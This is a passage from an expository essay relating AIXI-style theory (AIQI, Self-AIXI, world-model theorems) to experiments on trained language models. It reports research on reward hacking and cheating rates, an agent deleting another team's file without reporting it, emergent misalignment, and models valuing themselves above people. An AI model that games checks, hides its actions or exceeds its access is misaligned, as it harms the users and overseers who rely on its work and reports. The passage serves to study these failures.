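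$$R_{t,H}=(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\gamma^k\,r_{t+k}$$

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the factor $1-\gamma$ keeps the return in the same range. AIQI rounds the return down to one of $M$ evenly spaced values, so that it has only finitely many possible returns to predict.

Each hypothesis reads the history and a possible next action, and gives a probability to every value of the return. AIQI averages these forecasts, starting from prior weights and updating them by Bayes's theorem. If $\psi$ is the averaged forecast, the expected return of action $a$ after history $h$ is

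$$\hat Q(h,a)=\sum_z z\,\psi(z\mid h,a)$$

where $z$ runs over the possible values. AIQI usually takes the action with the highest expected return. With a small fixed probability $\tau$ it picks an action at random instead. It never forecasts what it will see, and it never searches through possible futures.

A return over 50 steps is unknown until those steps have passed. AIQI therefore adds returns to its record only at intervals at least as long as the horizon. It keeps a separate mixture of hypotheses for each position in the interval and uses the mixtures in rotation, so each has all the past returns it needs when AIQI uses it.

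This short-sighted rule can lead to good long-term plans because AIQI's forecasts include the effects of its own later behaviour. When it learns to act better in one situation, the value of the actions that lead there gradually rises. Suppose a door leads to a room with a button that gives a reward. At first AIQI presses the button only by accident, so opening the door seems nearly worthless. Once it has learned to press the button, high returns follow whenever it opens the door, and it learns to open the door as well.

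### What AIQI can guarantee

Kim and Lee's main theorem concerns the difference between the expected return of the best possible agent and that of AIQI, starting from the same history. For any tolerance $\varepsilon$ above zero, a designer can choose AIQI's settings so that, with probability 1,

$$\limsup_{t\to\infty}\bigl(V^*_\nu(h_{<t})-V^{\text{AIQI}}_\nu(h_{<t})\bigr)\le\varepsilon$$

The shortfall eventually stays below any given number larger than $\varepsilon$. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the designer accepts a shortfall of 0.1. AIQI can meet this target by acting at random on one step in 1,000, rounding returns to 1,000 levels, looking 66 steps ahead and recording returns every 104 steps. The theorem gives no limit on how long this might take.

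AIXI cannot have the same guarantee because it is deterministic, and Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic agent can keep its shortfall below 1/4 in every computable environment. This result doesn't apply to AIQI because AIQI takes random actions. Random actions would also have made AIXI leave its place and find a better reward in the earlier example.

Random exploration is dangerous, though, if some mistakes are permanent. Suppose one of two actions is always fatal. An agent that explores at random on one step in 1,000 has a 0.0005 chance of taking the fatal action at each step, so it has about a 63% chance of dying within 2,000 steps. The theorem still holds because an agent in a trap counts as optimal.

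The guarantee also depends on a grain of truth, meaning that each of AIQI's mixtures must give some prior weight to the correct forecast of AIQI's own returns. For AIXI, the true environment only has to be among those it considers. Because AIQI gives up the world model, it faces the same self-reference problem as embedded agents. Kim and Lee also use a reflective oracle to show that the grain-of-truth condition can hold.

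They also compared computable versions of the two agents on a biased game of rock-paper-scissors, a small poker game and a 4×4 grid. Both versions used a simple, fast predictor in place of a universal one. The AIQI version did better with the same computing time because it does no planning. The AIXI version can reach optimal play, but only with orders of magnitude more computation. These tasks are too small to show which approach would work better in a complicated world.

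### Learning from someone else's records

AIXI does have one advantage over AIQI. Hutter proved that if any agent could learn to act optimally from a history that some other policy produced, AIXI could too. Theorists call an agent with this property *self-optimizing*. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI is not self-optimizing, even allowing for a small shortfall.

The counterexample can be pictured as a bakery. Making a loaf takes several steps and earns a reward of 1 if every step goes right, and 0 otherwise. Sweeping the floor earns 0.3. Both agents learn from the records of a careless baker who spoils 85% of the loaves he starts. AIQI learns that starting a loaf leads to an average reward of 0.15, so it prefers to sweep. AIXI can learn from the same records what each step does to the dough, and then plan to do every step correctly for a reward of 1.

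AIQI's forecast is accurate about the baker, but it doesn't show what a more careful worker could achieve. If AIQI worked in the bakery, its own accidents and improvements would eventually correct this. AIQI's learning is therefore on-policy in a stronger sense than AIXI's. AIXI may stay ignorant of actions it never takes, but what it learns about the dough doesn't depend on who was baking.

### Self-AIXI between the two

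In 2023, before AIQI, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, had removed AIXI's planning but kept its world model. Self-AIXI, as the previous section described, looks one step ahead and relies on its self-model for the rest. With $\xi$ for its mixture over environments and $\zeta$ for its mixture over policies, it chooses

$$a_t=\arg\max_a Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h_{<t},a)$$

The chosen action is at least as good as the behaviour the self-model predicted. This action then becomes part of the history, so the self-model learns to predict it, and the next choice can improve on it. AIXI plans by recomputing the whole tree of futures at every step, while Self-AIXI gradually stores its improvements in its predictions about itself. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* describes Self-AIXI as an extreme case in which two interacting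 models entirely replace planning.

Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's. They chose this standard partly because earlier work had shown that agents that meet stronger ones die with certainty. Their proof assumes that Self-AIXI's own policy is among those it considers, and that a technical condition holds, which they find plausible but don't prove. Kim and Lee regard the assumptions as unjustified. They show that Self-AIXI becomes nearly optimal without the technical condition if it explores at random, as AIQI does.

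Catt and colleagues see a safety advantage in keeping an agent's beliefs about its environment separate from its beliefs about its own policy. People could examine the self-model on its own, which would make the agent easier to interpret than one that mixes its components together. Catt and colleagues add that this advantage disappears if the self-model is a black box, as a large neural network usually is.

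### What each agent can reuse when the reward changes

AIQI's guarantee applies whether the reward is for baking bread, for red lights or for paperclips on a scale, provided the grain of truth holds. The argument from AIXI to the orthogonality thesis could therefore start from AIQI almost unchanged, with "nearly the best in the long run" in place of "the best on average". This means the argument doesn't depend on AIXI's separation of prediction from reward.

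The separability of parts is a different matter. Suppose an agent has three buttons, each of which turns on a coloured light with these probabilities:

| Button | Red | Blue | Green | Average reward if red pays 1 | Average reward if green pays 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Red has paid for a long time, and each agent has learned all it can. Then the reward moves from red to green.

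An agent with an explicit utility function presses button 2 as soon as the designer replaces the function, because it already knows which button produces green. AIXI has to discover the change from its percepts. After a few red lights without a reward, it will suspect that something else is now rewarded, and a single reward with a green light may be enough to convince it that green is. It can then use everything it knows about the buttons. Self-AIXI can also reuse its model of the lights, although its self-model still predicts that it will press button 1.

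The returns AIQI has learned for the three buttons, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, are no longer useful, and they give it no reason to prefer button 2 to button 3. It has to learn each button's return again.

This is slightly unfair to AIQI, since its history still includes every colour it has seen. One of its hypotheses might be that a button's return equals the proportion of green lights it has produced so far. A few new rewards could give this hypothesis a high weight, and AIQI would then recover quickly. But AIQI updates its hypotheses only on how well they predict returns. While red was rewarded, it had no reason to learn how the buttons produce green, so it has the raw records but not the knowledge that the new goal requires. A practical agent with limited memory would probably have discarded the records too.

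### Q-learning and its table of values

The best-known practical method of this kind is Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. In its simplest form the agent keeps a table with one number $Q(s,a)$ for each action $a$ in each state $s$ of the world. After it takes an action, receives reward $r$ and arrives in state $s'$, it adjusts one entry:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\bigl[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\bigr]$$

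The bracket is the difference between what the action now seems to be worth and the table's previous estimate, and $\alpha$ is the fraction of it that the agent corrects at each step. The maximum makes Q-learning better than AIQI at learning from other people's records, because it values the state $s'$ by the best action available there, even if the policy that produced the records seldom took that action. In the bakery, Q-learning could learn to bake carefully from the records of a baker who seldom did.

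But it has the same difficulty with a new reward. If an agent chooses among three buttons and ignores later rewards, with $\alpha$ at 0.1, its value for button 1 falls by a tenth each time the button gives no reward. The value drops from 0.8 to below 0.5 after five presses, so the agent soon tries another button. Larger problems take much longer. In a building with a thousand rooms, a table of values for reaching the kitchen gives a direction to take from every room. If the goal becomes the library, most of these directions may be wrong, even though the doors haven't moved. An agent with a map of the building could use it for both goals.

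### World models that leave out what doesn't pay

A world model doesn't guarantee that an agent's knowledge is reusable. MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess, shogi and Atari video games, is an example. It plans ahead with a model it learned itself, but its designers trained that model to predict rewards, the value of positions and which moves a search would favour, rather than what the board or screen would look like. They also trained the program to choose good moves directly by imitating the results of its own searches.

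The theory behind such designs calls two models *value-equivalent* if they give the same answers about value for the policies and value functions that matter. For a value function $v$, models $m$ and $m'$ have to agree that

$$\mathbb{E}_m\bigl[r+\gamma v(s')\mid s,a\bigr]=\mathbb{E}_{m'}\bigl[r+\gamma v(s')\mid s,a\bigr]$$

Value-equivalent models may disagree about anything that cancels out of this average. While red gives the reward, a model that includes only "red" and "not red" is value-equivalent to the full model of the three buttons. The agent can plan just as well with it, and it is easier to learn. After the reward moves to green, the simpler model is nearly useless because it treats green and blue as the same.

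Catt and colleagues compare several agents by what they learn and whether they plan. The table below uses their classification and adds AIQI. "Policy learning" means the agent stores what it has learned about how to act. DQN is a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network instead of a table of action values.

| Agent | World model | Planning | Policy learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Yes | Yes | No |
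| Self-AIXI | Yes | No | Yes |
| MuZero | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AIQI | No | No | Yes |
| DQN | No | No | Yes |

MuZero is marked "Yes" for having a world model, but unlike AIXI's, its model doesn't have to predict whole percepts. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people now use "world model" for many things, including learned simulators, video generators and models that predict future observations and actions together. It adds that models may represent different components of the world, depending on what is useful for prediction and decision-making. A model that keeps only what is useful for one goal has that goal built into it, even if the model is a separate part of the program.

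### Agents that can pursue many goals

Each agent so far has learned from one reward. An agent that can pursue many goals on request needs to know much more. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that anyone who can give such an agent goals and watch its choices can reconstruct an approximate model of its environment, whether or not the designers built one in.

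The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, which the agent can fully observe. Every state is reachable from every other, and the probabilities of moving between states never change. The agent chooses its actions deterministically, based on the goal and the history. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several sequences. The number of subgoals in the longest sequence is the goal's *depth*. For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

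Let $P$ be the true probability that an action in one state leads to another, and $\hat P$ the estimate that an outsider can extract. Then

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Suppose $P$ is 0.8 and the agent always achieves at least 90% of the best possible chance of success. If the agent can handle goals of depth 51, the estimate is within about 0.084 of the truth, and at depth 5,001 the estimate is within about 0.0084.

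Suppose an experimenter wants to extract from an agent how often button 1 produces a red light. She gives the agent a goal it can meet in either of two ways, by getting at most 7 red lights from the next ten presses or by getting more than 7. Its first move shows which one it is attempting. An optimal agent chooses "more than 7", which has a probability of about 0.68. If she changes the number to 8, the agent switches to "at most 8", which has a probability of about 0.62. From the switch, she can infer that red comes up about eight times in ten, without looking inside the agent or seeing any of the lights.

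As the previous section described, it is hard to infer an agent's beliefs from its choices when its values are also unknown. Here that ambiguity doesn't arise, because the experimenter sets the goal and assumes the agent is good at achieving it. Richens and colleagues present their result as completing a set of three inferences. Planning works out a policy from a model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning works out a goal from a policy and a model, and their algorithm works out a model from a policy and a goal.

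They tested a simplified version in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. As the agents gained experience and could handle longer goals, the average error of the extracted model fell at roughly the rate the formula predicts. This happened even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions.

A second theorem shows that nobody can recover the probabilities from the choices of agents that seek only immediate outcomes. Such an agent needs to know which button is most likely to produce red, but it makes the same choice whether that button's probability is 0.8 or 0.6.

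*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the original assumptions. The agent may act partly at random, and it need not see the whole state of the environment. For agents that act at random, the proof requires $\delta$ to be below one half and gives a less accurate estimate. So an agent cannot avoid learning about its environment just by randomizing. Cifuentes also shows that competence at goals with only two alternatives, a much smaller set, is enough.

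### How this fits with AIQI

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. This is compatible with Kim and Lee's result because the two concern different kinds of generality. AIQI can learn to do well in a vast range of environments, but it pursues only one stream of reward in each and doesn't have to be ready for a change of goal. The agents in Richens and colleagues' theorem must handle many goals in a single environment, including some that depend sensitively on the environment's exact probabilities.

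One could turn AIQI into the second kind of agent by including a command in each observation and rewarding it for obeying. If it became good enough at following long and varied commands, the theorem suggests that its choices would encode a model of its world, even though no part of it would be designed to predict percepts.

For the same reason, the theorem doesn't show that the agent has separable parts. It concerns the agent's policy, so it also applies to a look-up table like Block's with entries for every goal. The experimenter could query the table and reconstruct the probabilities of the lights, although no entry describes a light. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

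A planner with a completely new goal could still, in principle, use the extracted model to do well without further experience. In this sense a generally capable agent's knowledge is separable from its goals, even if the agent has no separate parts for them. But the formula allows large relative errors for rare events. If a transition has a probability of 0.001, an agent of depth 51 with the same 90% success rate could be wrong about it by more than six times that amount. A new goal might depend on such an event, for instance if it gives reward only in an emergency that the agent didn't need to understand for its old goals.

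### Pretraining as approximate universal prediction

Language models are an important test of how well AIXI's design describes real systems. Developers usually train them in two stages. In *pretraining*, a neural network learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a very large collection of text. Later, reinforcement learning rewards the model for outputs that people or automatic checks judge good. This looks roughly like AIXI's design, in which a reward is added to a predictor.

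Pretraining resembles Solomonoff's method fairly closely. A network in pretraining receives a penalty in bits for each token, just as Sterkenburg's forecasters did for each symbol. The total penalty is about the length to which the network could compress the text, so better prediction means better compression.

Training of this kind can also produce Bayesian averaging without anyone programming it. Suppose a network trains on unlabeled sequences of coin tosses, half from a coin that lands heads 80% of the time and half from one that lands heads 20% of the time. After a single head, the forecast for a second head with the lowest average penalty is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, which is what Bayes's theorem gives. A network that minimizes its penalty has to learn to output this number, and its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what it computes, then encode the prior and the updating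 rule.

The next step is to replace the two coins with a very wide range of programs. Genewein and colleagues cite work by Jordi Grau-Moya and others to argue that this approach could in principle reach the universal limit. On their view, pretraining on internet text approximates universal compression with limited resources, and the approximation improves with scale. They also cite Self-AIXI and AIQI as evidence that the predictor could take over most of what AIXI does. Following AIXI, turning such a predictor into a general agent would mean adding explicit planning, including search while the system is running.

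They leave open whether models learn to make decisions implicitly through reinforcement learning, and how close modern agent software comes to the ideal planner. They mention continual learning, very long contexts and robust planning as weaknesses of today's models. They also warn against comparing a trained model with an untrained AIXI, because AIXI is a learning algorithm. A fair comparison would give AIXI the same training data first.

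The priors also differ, since Solomonoff's weights come from a universal machine, while a language model's predictions depend on its architecture and on text that people wrote. Much of that text describes people who want things and act to get them. A network that predicts it well has to represent many human goals, if only as facts about characters and authors. The pretrained model needn't have any of these goals itself, but later training can build on its representations of them.

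### Where the comparison breaks down

AIXI keeps predicting after rewards arrive, and its formula keeps the predictions separate from the rewards. In a language model's later training, by contrast, Meulemans and colleagues observe that developers typically treat the pretrained predictor as "a mere initialization for the policy". Reinforcement learning then adjusts the same weights to make outputs like those that earned reward more probable. The model doesn't use its predictions to work out which outputs would succeed.

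This training also changes what the model's output means. Before it, a probability of 0.3 for the word "yes" is a belief that "yes" would come next in about 30% of similar texts. Afterwards, the number is part of a policy under which the model says "yes" about 30% of the time.

Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model, and in that case the ideal result has a simple form. If $p(y)$ is the pretrained probability of answer $y$, $r(y)$ its reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, training aims for

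$$\pi(y)=\frac{p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}p(y')\,e^{r(y')/\beta}}$$

This resembles AIXI's formula because it multiplies a factor for prediction by a factor for reward, but the model's output reflects only the product, as in the earlier trade between probabilities and utilities. Suppose "yes" starts at 0.3 and "no" at 0.7, only "yes" earns a reward of 1, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The model should end up saying "yes" about 76% of the time, but a model that started at 76% and received no reward would say it equally often. The network may still record somewhere in its weights how often people say "yes", but nothing in the training requires it to.

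A developer who saved a copy of the pretrained model can separate the factors again by comparing it with the finished model. She can also train a fresh copy with a different reward, which is one reason to expect that similar methods could produce capable models with quite different goals. This separability is useful, but it belongs to the process of making models, and the finished model has no reward term she can replace. Further training changes weights that also hold knowledge, and its effects can spread well beyond the task. In *emergent misalignment*, for example, training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave more widely.

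Software built around a language model can restore some of AIXI's separation of prediction from reward. A program could use a pretrained model to predict the probable result of each of several actions, score the predictions with a separate function, and take the action with the best score. The owner could then replace the scoring function without changing the model. Like Armstrong's oracle, though, this design relies on predictions that don't depend on any goal the model has. If the model has been trained with reinforcement learning, its predictions may also reflect which answers earned reward.

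People usually change a language model's task by giving it a new instruction. It can write a poem and then look for a bug, using the same weights and much of the same knowledge. This makes it more like the agents in Richens and colleagues' theorem than like AIQI with a single reward, although text and the real world are far from the small, fully visible environments in the theorem. An instruction reaches the model as part of its input, much as information about what is rewarded reaches AIXI through its percepts. The model's tendency to follow instructions, or to refuse some of them, came from training. To change that tendency lastingly, a developer normally has to alter the weights that also store what the model knows.

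## Experiments on changing goals and abilities in trained models

Changing a model's weights to improve its behaviour often changes its abilities too, and researchers have measured by how much. If goals are independent of ability, developers should be able to train equally capable models to pursue very different goals. Changing a model's goals should also leave its knowledge intact, and vice versa, if the two are in separate parts of the model. Nobody can yet read a trained model's final goals directly, so nearly all the experiments measure behaviour instead.

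### The cost of safety training

A *reasoning model* is a language model that developers have trained to write out a long chain of thought before answering. Let $\mathcal{J}_r$ be its score on reasoning tasks, $\theta_0$ its weights before safety training and $\theta$ its weights afterwards. The effect of the training on reasoning is

$$\Delta_r=\mathcal{J}_r(\theta)-\mathcal{J}_r(\theta_0)$$

When this number is negative, the loss is called the *safety tax*. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the term this way and proposes a training method meant to avoid the loss.

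In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured the loss of ability in s1.1-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion weights. They further trained separate versions of it on two sets of 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals, going through each set five times. Each refusal follows a short fixed thought in the DirectRefusal set and a long chain of thought in the SafeChain set. The researchers then asked each version 1,000 new harmful questions and tested it on three sets of hard problems in mathematics and science.

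| Version of the model | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After reasoning training and DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After reasoning training and SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Safety training with DirectRefusal lowered the model's reasoning accuracy by about 31 points, and SafeChain lowered it by about 7. Earlier reasoning training had more than tripled the model's rate of harmful answers. These results are evidence against the view that ability and conduct are separable parts of a model, at least under fairly crude training methods.

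This loss of ability is much weaker evidence against the independence of goals, because its size depends so heavily on the training data. DirectRefusal teaches a model to think briefly as well as to refuse, and brief thinking would probably hurt its mathematics whatever it refused. Training on SafeChain lowered the score of a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek by only 1 point on a test of graduate-level science. Huang and colleagues suspect the drop was small because a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain text. The gain in safety was also small, with harmful answers falling from 50.7% to 42.1%.

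A third model, LIMO32B, lost 8 points on the science test after SafeChain, while its share of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. It got no safer, so "tax" is a misleading name for its loss. Some of the damage may come from training a model on text unlike its own. One question that Huang and colleagues count as harmful asks for the "f word" in Spanish. After SafeChain, s1.1-32B still tried to answer it but no longer got it right.

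The most capable version in the table was also the most harmful, although nobody had trained it to be harmful. Its readiness to answer harmful questions evidently did not stop it from solving hard problems, which supports the independence of intelligence and goals. The support is limited because answering whatever people ask is a behavior that need not reflect a goal of causing harm.

Later researchers have tried to reduce the loss of reasoning ability caused by safety training. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several attempts, including a method called RPSA that freezes the weights most important for reasoning during safety training. The method depends on the model being able to learn safer conduct mostly through other weights, which would make conduct and reasoning modestly separable.

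Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, carried out a much larger search in 2026. They had AI agents invent training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad conduct, including deception and sycophancy, in models with between 2 and 7 billion weights. The agents were copies of Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the company Anthropic. Each method got about half an hour of training on one processor. A separate program then measured how much of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed:

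$$\text{closed}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{baseline}}{1-\text{baseline}}$$

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that AI agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score for deception, equivalent to raising a model's score on an honesty test from 0.40 to 0.91. The best idea from human researchers closed 20%, though they had no chance to revise their ideas after seeing results. For all ten kinds of conduct, the leading method also improved scores on a test that the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

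The program disqualified methods that lowered scores on tests of general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions. Anthropic says in its summary that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities", which is a little stronger than this check can support. A method failed only if the whole 95% confidence interval for its score lay below that of the original model, so small losses could pass. The check would also miss losses in other abilities.

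The agents also tried roughly 150 methods for each failure, and the program threw out those that visibly reduced the model's abilities. So the experiment shows that safety training can avoid a visible loss of ability, not that it usually does. Human researchers proposed ideas for seven of the ten failures, and for three of those, none of their ideas both passed the ability check and scored above zero.

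These results are good evidence that models with about the same measured ability can behave very differently. They are weaker evidence that goals and abilities depend on separate parts of a model, because a search through many kinds of training can find one that changes honesty without affecting arithmetic even if both rely on the same weights.

### Cheating rates in capable models

AI agents often *reward hack*, meaning they get a good score by fooling the check instead of doing the task. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often each of 20 models cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, cheating in 0.8% of runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%.

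Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports cheating rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the highest of all. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report it.

The tracker does not match models by ability, so this does not directly demonstrate the orthogonality thesis by showing equally intelligent models pursuing different goals. Google uses the name Flash for its faster and cheaper models, and an agent that cannot do a task honestly has more to gain from cheating. The uncertainty is also large. For Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, the confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

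Matching the models by their benchmark scores might not solve the problem, because cheating can inflate those scores. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity puzzles that require finding a hidden piece of text. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the puzzles, but only 26.1% without cheating. Cheating inflated some models' results as much as fivefold.

AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, also measured cheating on cybersecurity tasks. An automated monitor checked each model's reasoning and actions for steps outside the rules. AISI treats the rates as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cheating. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of 475 runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6-Sol in 12.6%, with no steady rise or fall across versions. Claude 4.7 Opus cheated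 in 9.1%.

The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* quotes AISI's explanation that cheating depends substantially on how developers train a model, "and not just raw capability". If that is right, a model's ability does not determine how it behaves, as one would expect if goals are independent of intelligence. Gray Swan's figures are consistent with this. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and its successor Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, so newer models do not necessarily cheat more.

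A model's behavior is still a poor guide to its final goals, because it can change a lot while the model stays the same. When Kouremetis told models not to cheat, listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. However, four models cheated more under stricter instructions.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found an even larger effect in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents running on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty, 33% of them cheated, compared with 94% of those who saw that a teammate had cheated and that the result had been accepted.

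That is a difference of 61 points, about as large as the gap between the best and worst models on Gray Swan's tracker, though the tasks were different. The models' weights were the same in both conditions, so any final goals stored in them were too. The effect also lasted beyond the first task. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had seen only an empty record.

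Musheno, in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, places current cases of misbehaviour in a grey area between unintentional harm and persistent harmful goals. Low cheating rates are equally ambiguous. An agent might refrain from cheating because it aims to do the job properly, expects to be caught, or can solve the task without help. None of these measurements tests whether a model's parts are separable, since the researchers did not change one part and then examine the rest.

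### Narrow training with broad effects

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained several language models on a narrow set of examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then gave toxic and otherwise harmful replies to general questions unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues named this effect *emergent misalignment*. It was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model. On a selected set of questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time.

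Two comparison groups help to explain this effect. It did not appear in models trained on secure code, or in models trained on insecure code in examples that presented it as educational. The second group is more revealing because those models also learned to write insecure code. The two sets of insecure-code examples differed in what they implied about the assistant, which exposed an unsuspecting user to attack in one set and helped someone learn about security in the other.

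A Bayesian calculation shows how such narrow training could affect a model's answers on other subjects. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.99 to the assistant in its training text being helpful and 0.01 to it being malicious. Suppose a malicious assistant is also 100 times as likely to slip in a security flaw. After one example of such a flaw, the probability of malice is about 0.50, and after two it is about 0.99. A malicious assistant would also give bad advice about medicine or money, so the model's answers on those subjects should change as well. If the user asked for the flaw, both kinds of assistant are about equally likely to supply it, so the probabilities stay about the same. Real training changes weights gradually and does not explicitly apply Bayes's theorem, but an update like this one would fit the results.

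*Re-Emergent Misalignment* offers a different account, in which narrow training wears away a model's earlier safety training. On this view, the model could already produce the bad conduct before developers trained it to be safe. Both accounts may be partly right, since removing a trained tendency to be helpful would also make a malicious character more likely.

Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on invented documents that described reward hacks, then used reinforcement learning to train it on coding tasks from a real production process. Its scores for misaligned behaviour rose on all six evaluations once it was hacking successfully in more than 2% of episodes. Faisal reports that Anthropic published a related result in August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously.

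Training a model to behave well in one setting does not always improve its behavior in others. Anthropic trained a model to behave well in ethical dilemmas similar to those in one of its tests for harmful actions by AI agents. The model did much better on that test but no better on separate automated audits. Anthropic considers this kind of training risky, because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it.

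Emergent misalignment is strong evidence that changing one of a model's habits can change the rest of its conduct. Its implications for separating goals from knowledge, as AIXI's formula does, are much less clear, because a model that becomes malicious on every subject may still know everything it knew before. The breadth of the change even suggests that many kinds of conduct depend on something they share, which researchers might be able to find and adjust.

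### Directions for character traits

While a language model runs, it represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers, called *activations*. A simple way to look for a trait such as sycophancy is to compare the average activations $h$ for responses that show the trait with those for responses that do not:

$$v=\text{mean}(h\mid\text{trait})-\text{mean}(h\mid\text{no trait})$$

The difference $v$ is a direction in the space of activations. Researchers can add a multiple of it while the model is running, which changes the activation $h$ to $h+\alpha v$. If $v$ controls the trait, a positive $\alpha$ should strengthen it and a negative $\alpha$ should weaken it.

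OpenAI studied emergent misalignment with a more elaborate technique and found a direction it calls a "misaligned persona". According to HatchWorks' *AI Model Misbehavior in 2026*, strengthening this direction produces harmful behaviour across unrelated subjects. That fits the idea that narrow training changed something that many kinds of behaviour share.

Such a direction looks more like a separate goal component than anything else in a trained network. To count as one, it should be possible to adjust it without disturbing the model's knowledge. Suppose the network records something else, such as its confidence in an answer, along a direction $w$. Adding $\alpha v$ changes that reading by

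$$\alpha\,(w\cdot v)$$

which is zero only if the two directions are at right angles. If $v=(1,0)$ and $w=(0.2,\,0.98)$, the directions are about 78 degrees apart, and a push with $\alpha=5$ still changes the confidence reading by 1. Bostrom's picture of intelligence and goals as orthogonal axes was a metaphor, but here one can measure the angle.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found directions in the activations of two small open models that corresponded to evil, sycophancy and making up facts. When they steered a model against a trait it had already acquired, the trait weakened, but the model also did worse on a test of general knowledge. It worked better to add the direction during training, which reduced how much the weights changed toward the trait, and then remove it afterwards. This caused little loss of ability. The traits could therefore be partly separated from knowledge, and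 how far depended on the method. A trait such as sycophancy is not a final goal, since a model could flatter people for many different reasons.

### Preferences that become more coherent with scale

A model may have something closer to goals if its choices follow a consistent ranking. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes and looked for a utility function that fit the answers.

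A model's choices won't necessarily be consistent in this way. Three outcomes form three pairs, so there are eight possible patterns of choice, and two of them are circular, like the tea drinker's preferences. A model that answered at random would therefore make circular choices a quarter of the time, while one that always followed a utility function would never make them.

Mazeika and colleagues found that current models made highly coherent choices, and that larger models were more coherent. They conclude that value systems emerge in these models "in a meaningful sense". Some of the values were unwelcome, and in some cases a model valued itself above people. They propose studying these values and altering them through training, which they call utility control.

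Mazeika and colleagues' result bears on Taylor's argument that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values. It suggests that preferences become more consistent as ability increases, so the two are not fully independent. But an agent can have consistent preferences whatever it values most. They also report that larger models have more similar preferences. If intelligence caused this similarity, it would be evidence against the independence of intelligence and goals. A simpler explanation is that developers train large models on much of the same text and with similar methods.

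The experiment also may not have measured goals at all. A model has nothing at stake when it chooses between two imaginary outcomes, and it may act differently when it has a task to do. It might also be predicting what a sensible speaker would say, and a better predictor would portray that speaker more consistently. Forcing a choice between two options can make indifference, or a habit of picking the first option, look like a preference.

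Even if the preferences are real, a utility function can fit a model's answers without being a part of the model. One could also fit a utility function to a look-up table of answers. The finding therefore does not support the claim that a model's goals and abilities are separable parts.

### Whether reward becomes the goal

AIXI seeks reward by definition, but a network trained with rewards may not. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that such a network generally will not seek reward. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. If the task is to eat pizza, a reward optimizer would skip the pizza to get the reward.

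Turner's argument starts from what reward does during training. In a simple policy-gradient method, the weights $\theta$ change after each action $a$ in situation $s$ by

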